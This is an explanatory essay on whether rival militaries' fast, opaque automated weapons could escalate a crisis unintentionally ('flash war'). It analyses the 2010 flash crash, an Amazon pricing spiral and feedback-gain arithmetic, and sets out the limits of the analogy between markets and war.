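# Fast, Opaque Military AI and Unintended Escalation: Do Rivals Share an Interest in Slower, More Readable Systems?

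## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Armed forces increasingly use software to watch, decide and shoot, and some of that software acts faster than any person can follow. Since about 2015, some strategists and arms-control scholars have warned that two such forces could escalate a crisis into a war that neither government chose. They call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated programs traded with one another.

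Suppose two navies each keep a dozen uncrewed patrol boats around a group of islands that both countries claim. The boats pass within a few hundred metres of each other every day. For self-defence, each side has programmed its boats to jam the radar of any foreign boat that closes at high speed, and to fire back if attacked. Boats in the same fleet share data, so an alarm on one puts all of them on alert. One night a steering fault swings a boat towards one from the other fleet, which jams it. The faulty boat's fleet uses software that treats jamming as the start of an attack, so it fires back. Twenty seconds later six boats are sinking, although everything except the steering worked as designed. Each admiral has a log in which the other side moved first.

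Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of emerging technology, described a similar danger on the India–Pakistan border to Paul Scharre for his book *Army of None* (2018). She worried less about a single machine than about networks in which one system's permission to escalate in self-defence carries over to others. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that states have shot down many intruding drones without starting a larger fight, perhaps because nobody disputed whose airspace it was. When both countries claim the territory, as with the islands, the one that loses a drone may feel compelled to retaliate to defend its claim.

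### The argument in five steps

1. Competition rewards speed. Military theorists have long tied advantage to observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy, as Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) recount in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*. A government that would rather keep people in charge may still hand decisions to machines because its rival has. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if a competitor's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Michael Horowitz and Scharre quote him in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021).

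2. Speed removes human pauses. During the Cold War both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, and officers had time to check them, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that weapons built to react in a split second leave no room for that kind of checking.

3. Interacting systems behave in ways neither side tested. Each navy can try out its boats against a guess at the other's software, but only a guess, since competitors do not share their algorithms, as Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

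4. Each side misreads the result. An admiral who sees jamming and gunfire cannot tell from outside whether a person ordered it, a rule fired as intended, or something broke. In a crisis the cautious assumption is that somebody ordered it, and people acting on that assumption may then escalate on purpose.

5. Both sides would therefore gain from slower, more readable systems, provided each could check that the other complied. The proviso is a heavy one. Altmann and Sauer observe that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and one that picks its own targets may be a single software setting, which its owner could change back minutes after an inspection.

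The claim about untested interactions is probably the least intuitive of these, but a harmless case illustrates it. In April 2011 the price of a biology textbook on Amazon climbed above $23 million. One bookseller's program undercut a rival by setting its price at 0.9983 times the rival's. The rival's program set its own price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's, probably because the rival did not own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27 per cent each full round. At that rate a book listed at $135 passes $23 million in 51 rounds. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and testing either program against a seller with steady prices would have found nothing wrong.

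The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, which shows that a loop can run away over weeks if nobody is watching it. A fast enough loop can run away before anyone watching can stop it.

One can accept the danger and still reject the remedy. A navy that slows its boats while its rival does not may lose them. Boats that are easy to predict are also easy to trick, a tactic Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". A CNAS commentary (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without a decision by policymakers. This objection is strongest for the move from a skirmish to a war, because leaders have usually still had a choice at that point. The historical record comes from forces in which people gave the orders at nearly every level, so it is a weaker guide to forces in which they don't, but it is still the best base rate available.

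### Escalation and crisis stability

*Dangerous Thresholds* (RAND Corporation, 2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because these thresholds are subjective, one side can see an action as a major step while the other sees it as routine.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that its action raises the stakes. In the First World War, for example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of a decisive advantage, and drew the United States into the war against it.

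Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's deliberate action unintentionally crosses a line that matters to the other side. In 1995, during NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation.

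Accidental escalation starts from something the leadership never ordered, such as a malfunction or a false alarm. The standard example is a false alarm that did not lead to escalation. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If Soviet leaders had retaliated, they would have given the order themselves, but the escalation would still have been accidental because it would have started from a false alarm, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

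"Unintended escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation. In the story of the patrol boats, the steering fault was an accident. The jamming was inadvertent escalation, because somebody wrote the rule for it on purpose without knowing that the other fleet's software would treat jamming as an attack. Automated forces make a combined term necessary because a flash war would probably mix the two kinds, and investigators might never separate them.

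Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Altmann and Sauer take their definition from a 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which counted a weapon as destabilising if it increased the incentive to attack quickly, before leaders could gather reliable information and weigh their options. The same test applies to conventional forces. If two fleets of patrol boats face each other and the first to shoot will sink the other, both admirals have a reason to shoot first, even if both would prefer peace.

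### Who is in control, and who can understand the machine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once a person has switched it on. Scharre sorts systems by what the human operator can do. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervisor steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in in time; Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house.

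A supervisor on the loop has limited power to intervene, because signals take time to travel and people take time to notice a problem and decide how to respond. At machine speed, meaning a pace too fast for a person to assess and stop each step, the supervisor has little real authority. Scharre compares human control of high-speed trading to that of an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a highway, who has a steering wheel but is effectively a passenger.

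Software can contribute to unintended escalation even when a person approves every shot, because it also shapes what that person believes. Decision-support systems inform or advise commanders but do not fire weapons. They might flag a likely missile launch, rank targets or recommend a response. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an essay with a fictional flash war in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the Pacific, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre likewise expect that the race for speed could involve algorithms built as decision aids.

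Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence gives reason to doubt it. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, ties it to overconfidence early in a technology's life, when people expect more of it than it can deliver. The harm depends on the task. Overtrusting a calculator to split a restaurant bill is harmless, while overtrusting a poorly trained missile-warning algorithm could be catastrophic. Later, people may make the opposite error and distrust a system that has become reliable. Petrov's doubts about a new system served him well in 1983, but doubting every system at every stage would be a poor rule.

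A system is opaque if people cannot reliably explain or predict its behaviour from what they can see of it. Operator legibility is how well the people who field a system can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Rival legibility is how well an adversary can tell the same things. Horowitz and Scharre warn that commanders may not know what their own complex systems will do in some situations, and that governments may find a rival's capabilities and intentions harder to assess once those capabilities are in software. But Horowitz and Scharre also say AI might improve intelligence-gathering enough to expose more of what a rival has.

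These properties don't always occur together. A navy might understand its own boats thoroughly and reveal nothing about them. Another navy might publish one rule, such as that its boats will jam anything approaching faster than 30 knots. That rule would tell a rival something useful even if the boats' image-recognition software were obscure to its own engineers.

### How the idea developed

An early use of "flash war" was in Velez-Green's (2015) Defense One article *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, published in April as diplomats prepared to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Velez-Green, then a research intern at CNAS, discussed the Petrov incident and the Amazon price spiral alongside the 2010 crash. In his example, Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and strike back, and A's defences do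 the same. As the attacks grow, they trip preset limits that widen the list of targets. People who noticed early would still find it hard to stop, he argued, because whichever country stopped first would be exposed to the other. He recommended keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker", modelled on the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

Scharre's 2016 report is mostly about a narrower problem, a weapon that malfunctions and keeps firing at the wrong targets, perhaps on its own side, until it runs out of ammunition. The term "flash war" appears only in the conclusion. But the report contains what became the standard caution about the market comparison, that regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange but nobody can call "time out" in a war.

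In 2017 Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, made crisis stability central to the argument with a scenario of opposing drone swarms at close quarters. They concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so they are advocates as well as analysts. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asked whether something like a flash crash could happen in war, and he still posed it as a question in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. That seems right, because the term "flash war" names a hypothesis and no one has observed such a war.

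A battlefield "singularity" is the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with machine-driven combat. The term describes the quickening pace of combat without necessarily predicting an accident. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported that some Chinese military thinkers expected such a point. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania cautioned that the Chinese military had no formal AI strategy at the time and that its officers probably disagreed among themselves.

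The American counterpart is "hyperwar". The word dates back at least to the Second World War, when, according to MeriTalk (2018), it meant fighting in several theatres at once. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, gave it a new meaning in a 2017 article. The American Security Project quotes them as defining it as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Allen and Husain wanted the United States to be good at this kind of war. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they called for safer and more explainable AI to keep the country's competitive edge. A military might therefore want operator legibility for its own benefit, whatever its rivals do.

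## What happened in the flash crash of 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points. The fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010), and prices regained most of the sudden drop within half an hour. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that September.

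### From the first sale to the pause

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The E-mini settles in cash and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall in the market can sell E-minis as insurance and keep the shares.

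Market depth is the quantity of orders waiting near the current price, and it determines how much anyone can sell before the price moves. On the morning of 6 May, buyers had nearly $6 billion in orders waiting for E-minis. By 2:30 p.m., after a day of bad news about Greek government debt, those orders had fallen to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held. The staff report didn't name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its automated program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". A volume target is a reasonable precaution on most days, since a seller who makes up a small share of the trading shouldn't overwhelm the market. But the company had handled an earlier sale of that size more carefully, mixing manual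 trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes for the whole sale this time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, but traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total because they kept buying and reselling. The extra volume raised the program's quota, so it sold faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

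Then the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A selling rule based only on volume cannot distinguish such trading from real demand. If set at 9 per cent of volume, it would call for selling about 2,400 contracts, twelve times as many as these traders took on. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the morning's depth, and the price had dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

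At that point an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to activate when a chain of triggered orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened the market with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. By then some of the selling pressure had eased and buyers had come back, and the price soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was close to where it had been before the drop.

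The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. As prices recovered, it sold the remaining 40,000 or so at more than twice that rate, finishing by about 2:51. The sale alone therefore cannot explain the crash, and the shortage of buyers has to be part of the explanation.

People played a larger part in the crash of individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move. Their staff then had to decide whether to resume without knowing whether the data was faulty, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many withdrew. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder bids that firms post far from the market price to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. But over 98 per cent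 of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

### Did fast algorithms cause it?

Military writers often blame high-frequency trading algorithms for the crash. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton write that regulators' investigations revealed these algorithms to be the "primary drivers" of the crash, though they add that its definitive cause remains elusive. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of American retail advisers also named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the volatility that day.

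The best evidence on this point comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which uses confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. The records identify the account on each side of each trade and cover more than 15,000 accounts. Traders in this market carry no official labels, so the researchers sorted them by behaviour. They defined intermediaries as accounts that buy and sell all day and end up holding little. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three earlier days, finish those days with an average net position of no more than 5 per cent of its volume, and stay within a much tighter limit on how much its holdings varied during the day. The researchers labelled the 16 qualifying accounts with the most trades "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Because they used only the days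 before the crash to sort accounts, an account that behaved strangely on 6 May stayed in its group.

Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and tested whether the relationship changed during the fall. It changed for the market makers, but they found no significant change for the high-frequency traders, who never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on any of the four days, including 6 May. In the minutes before the low, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were ever willing to hold.

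High-frequency traders could do harm without changing how they traded. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34 per cent of selling into waiting bids, but 55 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. They were quick to take the last good bids, which costs slower traders a little on a calm day and speeds up the fall when bids are scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 draft concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it, which fits the evidence well. Calling them "primary drivers" is too strong, and the regulators' staff didn't do so. Applied to war, the more accurate account is arguably more worrying, because it means fast systems could contribute to a crisis without malfunctioning or changing their behaviour.

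Other accounts emphasise different causes. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the program also sold heavily during the recovery, which supports its point. Among the studies that Kirilenko and colleagues review, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash, while Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the trading which normally keeps futures and share prices in line may have broken down. Deliberate manipulation is another possible cause. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Kirilenko and colleagues' records cover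 only completed trades, so they cannot show how much such orders mattered.

### Feedback gain

Because thousands of traders were involved, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from programs reacting to one another. The Amazon price spiral of 2011 had only two participants, so the loop is easy to work out in full. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen described how a member of his biology laboratory at Berkeley went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* and found two new copies for sale, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

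Eisen watched the prices and recovered both rules. Profnath was the seller that undercut its rival, and bordeebook was the one that marked its copy up. If profnath charges some price *p*, bordeebook goes to 1.270589*p*, and profnath's next price is

0.9983 × 1.270589 × *p* ≈ 1.268 × *p*.

The two rules, applied to the $1,730,045.91 that the laboratory first saw, give $3,536,674 for bordeebook's copy two rounds later. Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57 at the end of the following day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, eight rounds later. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's rule set its price at $134.97.

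The number 1.268 is the loop's feedback gain, the factor by which an action has grown after each side has responded once. After *n* rounds, the loop has multiplied the starting value by the gain to the power *n*. A gain above one eventually makes even a tiny disturbance huge, and a gain below one makes it die out.

Profnath's rule alone would have pushed prices down, but bordeebook's markup more than offset this, so prices spiralled upward. Any markup above about 0.17 per cent would have done the same. Neither seller could have found the gain by studying its own program, because the gain is the product of two numbers and each seller had chosen only one of them.

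The same idea applies to the 2010 crash, though less neatly. Suppose that every contract the fund's program sold changed hands *m* times within the minute. Each contract sold would then add 0.09 × *m* contracts to the program's quota for the next minute. If *m* were three, the effect would fade, but once *m* passed 11, each minute's sales would generate larger sales in the next. This simplified picture leaves out prices, but it shows how a loop can be stable on a normal day and unstable on a bad one with no change to the code, because the gain depends on how everyone else is trading.

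A gain below one can still do damage. At 0.9, a disturbance eventually dies out, but the responses to it add up to nine times the size of the original shock. Something like this may have happened in the largest automated crash of recent years. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices collapsed after President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and exchanges automatically sell a borrower's holdings when the price falls to a set level. Each forced sale pushes the price towards the level that triggers the next one. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts the forced sales at more than $19 billion in roughly a day. Amberdata, a data vendor, counted $9.89 billion but found that 70 per cent of it took place within 40 minutes.

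Some exchanges used up the insurance funds that cover such losses. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), several of them then forcibly closed other traders' positions at the same time, on a larger scale than ever before. On one exchange, Hyperliquid, these closures totaled about $2 billion that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the process as "subcritical branching", meaning that each forced sale triggered, on average, fewer than one more. If that is right, the tariff news and the amount of borrowing contributed more to the crash than a runaway loop did. However, a law firm's review, SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, lists a deliberate attack among the explanations still in dispute.

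A similar argument followed the violent swings in Chinese technology shares in July 2026, which many investors blamed on algorithmic funds. *跌停潮之后* ("After the Wave of Limit-Down Falls"), a 2026 analysis published by the business site Huxiu, concluded that the funds had amplified the fall but not caused it. Because the funds used similar risk limits, they had to sell at the same time, and an adjustment that would have taken weeks happened in a few days.

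### How markets stop a spiral

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a set limit is crossed. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. None of them tripped on 6 May 2010, because the indices never fell far enough. The futures exchange's own pause did work, and it applied to every trader in the E-mini at once.

Pauses in the share market worked much less well, because each firm and each exchange had its own. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in several falling shares, including Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but CME Group found that brokers' orders went to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened and begun to recover. A halt on one exchange can make things worse if others stay open, and so can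 a firm's own decision to pull back from trading when everyone else is doing the same.

Regulators responded with a circuit breaker that applied across all American markets. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The SEC approved this for companies in the S&P 500 on 10 June 2010 and extended it to the larger Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds in September. Regulators had started work on it before anyone had a full explanation of the crash, as Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told a Senate committee in May. An advantage of circuit breakers is that their designers need to know which outcome is unacceptable, but not what will cause it. The SEC's staff also considered a "limit up/limit down" rule, which forbids trades outside a moving price band but lets trading continue within it. Exchanges began phasing in such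 a rule in 2013.

Circuit breakers can only give investors time to think. South Korea halts its share market for 20 minutes when the main index falls by 8 per cent. On 29 July 2026 this happened for the eighth time that year, as investors sold semiconductor shares over doubts about spending on artificial intelligence (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) reports another halt on 15 October. When investors have a reason to sell, they will usually still have it 20 minutes later. In 2010 a five-second pause was enough because little had happened to justify the last few minutes of the fall, and buyers returned once they had a moment to look.

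The crash is good evidence that simple rules, each sensible to the people who chose it, can combine to produce an outcome that none of them wanted. The fund's 9 per cent rule is the hardest to defend, yet it did little visible damage once buyers were back. The recovery is evidence that it helps to have an authority that can stop everyone at once without their consent. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, who would like to see circuit breakers in war, acknowledge that circuit breakers depend on this kind of central control. American markets could also undo some of the damage. After trading closed on 6 May, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all those made at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 2:40 levels.

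## Could two militaries' automated systems escalate in the same way?

Automated forces could react to each other as trading programs do, but the escalation would get out of control only if two conditions were met. The two sides' programmed responses, taken together, would have to be stronger than the actions that provoked them, and attacks would have to arrive too fast for people to intervene. Drones fighting at close range and some cyber operations might meet both conditions. Missiles fired across an ocean probably would not, because people could intervene while the missiles were in flight.

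### Two swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two governments believe war could break out. Each has deployed a swarm of armed drones, and the swarms are so close together that an attack would land almost at once. A radio link to a human operator can add a few seconds of delay, and the operator needs minutes to think. The software therefore has to determine by itself whether an attack has begun and whether to dodge or shoot back. Drones that wait may not survive to shoot, so each side has a reason to choose software that reacts to faint signs of an attack.

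Faint signs of an attack are often misleading. Altmann and Sauer's examples are sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm, and a malfunction. Sudden moves are a particular problem because drones also make them to dodge. If a hundred drones swerve to avoid an attack that isn't happening, the other swarm's software may classify the swerve as an attack.

Large swarms would also turn very rare errors into regular ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone checks for an attack ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100 million checks. A swarm of 100 drones would then produce a false alarm about every 28 hours. Over 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, it would produce about 11.

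Neither side could rehearse the encounter without the rival's software, and, as Altmann and Sauer point out, nobody can work out every possible outcome in advance. But a military mostly needs to know whether its own rules amplify whatever they respond to, and it can check much of that alone.

Altmann and Sauer say that the scenario also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons. In October 2016, the US Department of Defense demonstrated an experimental swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most of the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control and did not work together. He thought that small swarms might enter service within 15 to 20 years, and that combat too fast for people to manage might take 30 or 40. Jon Lindsay is more sceptical, and jokes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from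 Venus* (2023) that war at machine speed is always ten years away.

AI has improved quickly since then, so the software may be ready well before Scharre's dates. Armed forces would still have to buy the drones in bulk and work out how to fight with them, which could easily take longer than writing the code.

### Red lines that trigger one another

Escalation could also happen in steps. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which rival states guard their borders with millions of drones and program red lines into them. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening the rules. When one fleet crosses a line, the other attacks automatically, and that attack crosses a deeper red line set by the first side. Leaders who want to loosen the rules find it difficult and look weak to their own voters.

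A made-up set of rules shows how this could work:

- Country A's drones destroy any intruder, along with the base that launched it.
- If anyone strikes one of Country B's bases, B's drones attack the nearest enemy airfields.
- If anyone strikes one of A's airfields, A's drones attack the enemy's command centres.

Each rule might deter an attack if the rival knew about it, but together they lead from one stray drone to a strike on B's command centres. As with the booksellers' pricing rules, neither side chose the outcome.

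A chain like this stops at the first action that crosses none of the other side's lines, or at the first step that needs a person's approval. If A's government kept the decision about command centres for itself, the damage would end at the airfields. Critch and Tsimerman's story ends with a global war that kills almost everyone, which they offer as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. A chain of two or three steps is much easier to believe, because a war on that scale would require governments to automate nearly every step and leave it automated as losses grew.

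### A worked example

The swarm scenario is easier to analyse with numbers, although the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose each side answers every attack with 10 per cent more force than it received. If one side starts with 100 units of force, the other replies with 110, and the first side comes back with 121. The feedback gain is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 per round trip. If a round trip takes two seconds and nobody can intervene for a minute, there are 30 round trips, and force grows by a factor of

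1.21^30 ≈ 304.

If each side answers with 10 per cent less force than it received, the gain is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and after a minute the replies have shrunk to about 0.2 per cent of the first attack. People may die, but the exchange ends without anyone stepping in.

More generally, if *g* is the gain, *T* is the length of a round trip and *D* is the delay before anyone can intervene, force grows by a factor of *g* to the power *D*/*T*. The response rules set *g*, which determines whether there is a spiral at all, while the systems' speed determines *D*/*T* and therefore how far the spiral gets before a person can stop it. If each round trip took two minutes instead of two seconds, the gain would still be 1.21 and force would still spiral if nobody intervened, but somebody could intervene before the first round trip finished.

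*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly says that feedback loops can contribute to wars as well as financial crashes, but that flash crashes stand out for their speed. The report cites Lewis Fry Richardson, who modelled arms races as loops in which each country arms in response to the other. Those arms races took years, and some still ended in war.

The factor of 304 depends heavily on the assumptions. If each side added 5 per cent instead of 10, force would grow about 19-fold in the minute. At 20 per cent it would grow more than 56,000-fold, which is so absurd that something else would have to stop the exchange first. Halving the delay to 30 seconds would limit growth in the original loop to about 17-fold.

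One cautious side can be enough to prevent a spiral. If one side answers with 10 per cent more than it received and the other with 10 per cent less, the gain over each round is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the exchange slowly fades. However, the cautious side takes more fire than it returns.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, suggest that a system built to maximise the chance of winning may reply to an attack with a stronger one, because escalation can be the best immediate move. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

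The gain can exceed one even if both sides intend to reply in equal measure. If each side's software overestimates the damage to its side by 10 per cent and then matches that estimate, the gain is again 1.21. A reply with the same number of shots may also hit something the other side values far more, so even a rule of strict equality wouldn't guarantee a gain of one.

### How war differs from a stock market

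An exchange can halt all its traders, but no authority above states could halt two navies. Altmann and Sauer make this point, as does Johnson in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*. One navy can switch off its own boats, but that is like one stock exchange halting trade while the others stay open, which may have made matters worse in 2010. It is also more dangerous for a navy, because the other side's boats can sink the ones it has switched off.

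Deception is a second problem, and it probably makes surprises more likely in war than in markets. Traders hide their strategies and sometimes cheat, but they use the same exchange under the same rules, and regulators can reconstruct every trade afterwards. Militaries conceal far more and try to make enemy systems fail. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys discusses the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. Leys imagines Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school, so that the Harpy attacks first and Israel takes the blame. A third party could use the same trick to start a fight between two states that were both trying to avoid one.

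Crashes in tightly regulated markets don't imply that a flash war could erupt even faster on a battlefield, although Brown, Gould and Hamilton draw that inference. Markets are also unusually well connected. Thousands of programs respond to one price, and each can trade with any other within milliseconds. Most weapons can affect only what is within range, and many never meet an enemy system. A battlefield is less predictable than a market, but it usually offers fewer paths for a disturbance to spread. Shared data networks are an exception, since an alarm on one boat can reach the whole fleet.

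Military losses can't be reversed as market losses were in 2010, when buyers returned because shares had become cheap and exchanges cancelled the worst trades. If a ship is sunk, the deaths may give its government a reason to go on fighting. Leys notes that people who see their country as the victim of unlawful violence are more likely to favour war. So even if a clash between automated systems ended within a minute, it could push leaders towards a longer conflict.

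The physical limits of weapons make a spiral less likely. Scharre points out that AI won't change how long missiles and aircraft take to reach their targets. He estimates that missiles might arrive in 20 minutes, depending on the range, and that a back-and-forth exchange might last several hours, perhaps ten. At 20 minutes each way, there is time for only 15 round trips in ten hours. If force grew by a factor of 1.21 with each round trip, it would still increase about 17-fold. That would be catastrophic, but governments would have had 30 opportunities to stop, talk or surrender.

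Ammunition also limits the size of a local fight. In the worked example, the two sides would have to fire more than 3,300 shots between them for one shot to grow into a volley of 304. If each swarm had 100 drones with one shot apiece, both would be nearly out of ammunition after about 31 seconds, or sooner if drones destroyed one another before they could fire. But this limit doesn't give anyone time to prevent the fight, and a commander or another automated system could still bring in weapons from elsewhere.

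The largest difference is that leaders still choose whether to go to war. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike and called it off less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and bombed the Syrian airbase it had flown from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually calmed the exchange.

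An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, presents both cases as evidence that uncrewed aircraft encourage governments to take risks. That may be right, but people set the pace of each crisis, and in both somebody had time to stop. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, similarly argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. A flash war between whole countries is hard to imagine unless their leaders give automated systems far more authority than they have so far. A flash skirmish that leaves leaders with dead sailors, conflicting logs and a few hours to respond is much more plausible.

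### Where could a spiral outrun people?

How much automating decisions speeds up an exchange depends on how long an attack takes to arrive compared with how long people take to decide. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres in two seconds, so human decisions are the slowest part of a drone fight, and automating them speeds everything up. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. The flight is the slowest part of a missile exchange, so replacing a five-minute human decision with an instant one shortens each leg of the exchange only from 25 minutes to 20.

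In cyber operations, travel time is close to zero, so decision time limits how fast an exchange can move. Scharre expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner in cyberspace than elsewhere, and says that Russian attacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. However, an attacker often needs months to find a way into a well-defended network, and a method may stop working once the victim has seen it. A fast exchange would therefore mostly use up access that each side had prepared beforehand.

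The greater danger may be that a cyber exchange spreads into more sensitive systems, such as those used for nuclear command. According to Johnson, Chinese analysts regard intrusions into China's nuclear command networks as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy. An automated tool that followed a connection into such a network could therefore cause a nuclear scare without damaging anything.

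**Close-range swarms.** Decision time is also the limit here, for the reasons in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. The same would be true of patrol boats within gun range, and of jammers and lasers, whose effects travel at the speed of light. Distance is therefore a safety measure in itself. If two swarms stay 20 kilometres apart, drones flying at 30 metres a second need about 11 minutes to cover that distance.

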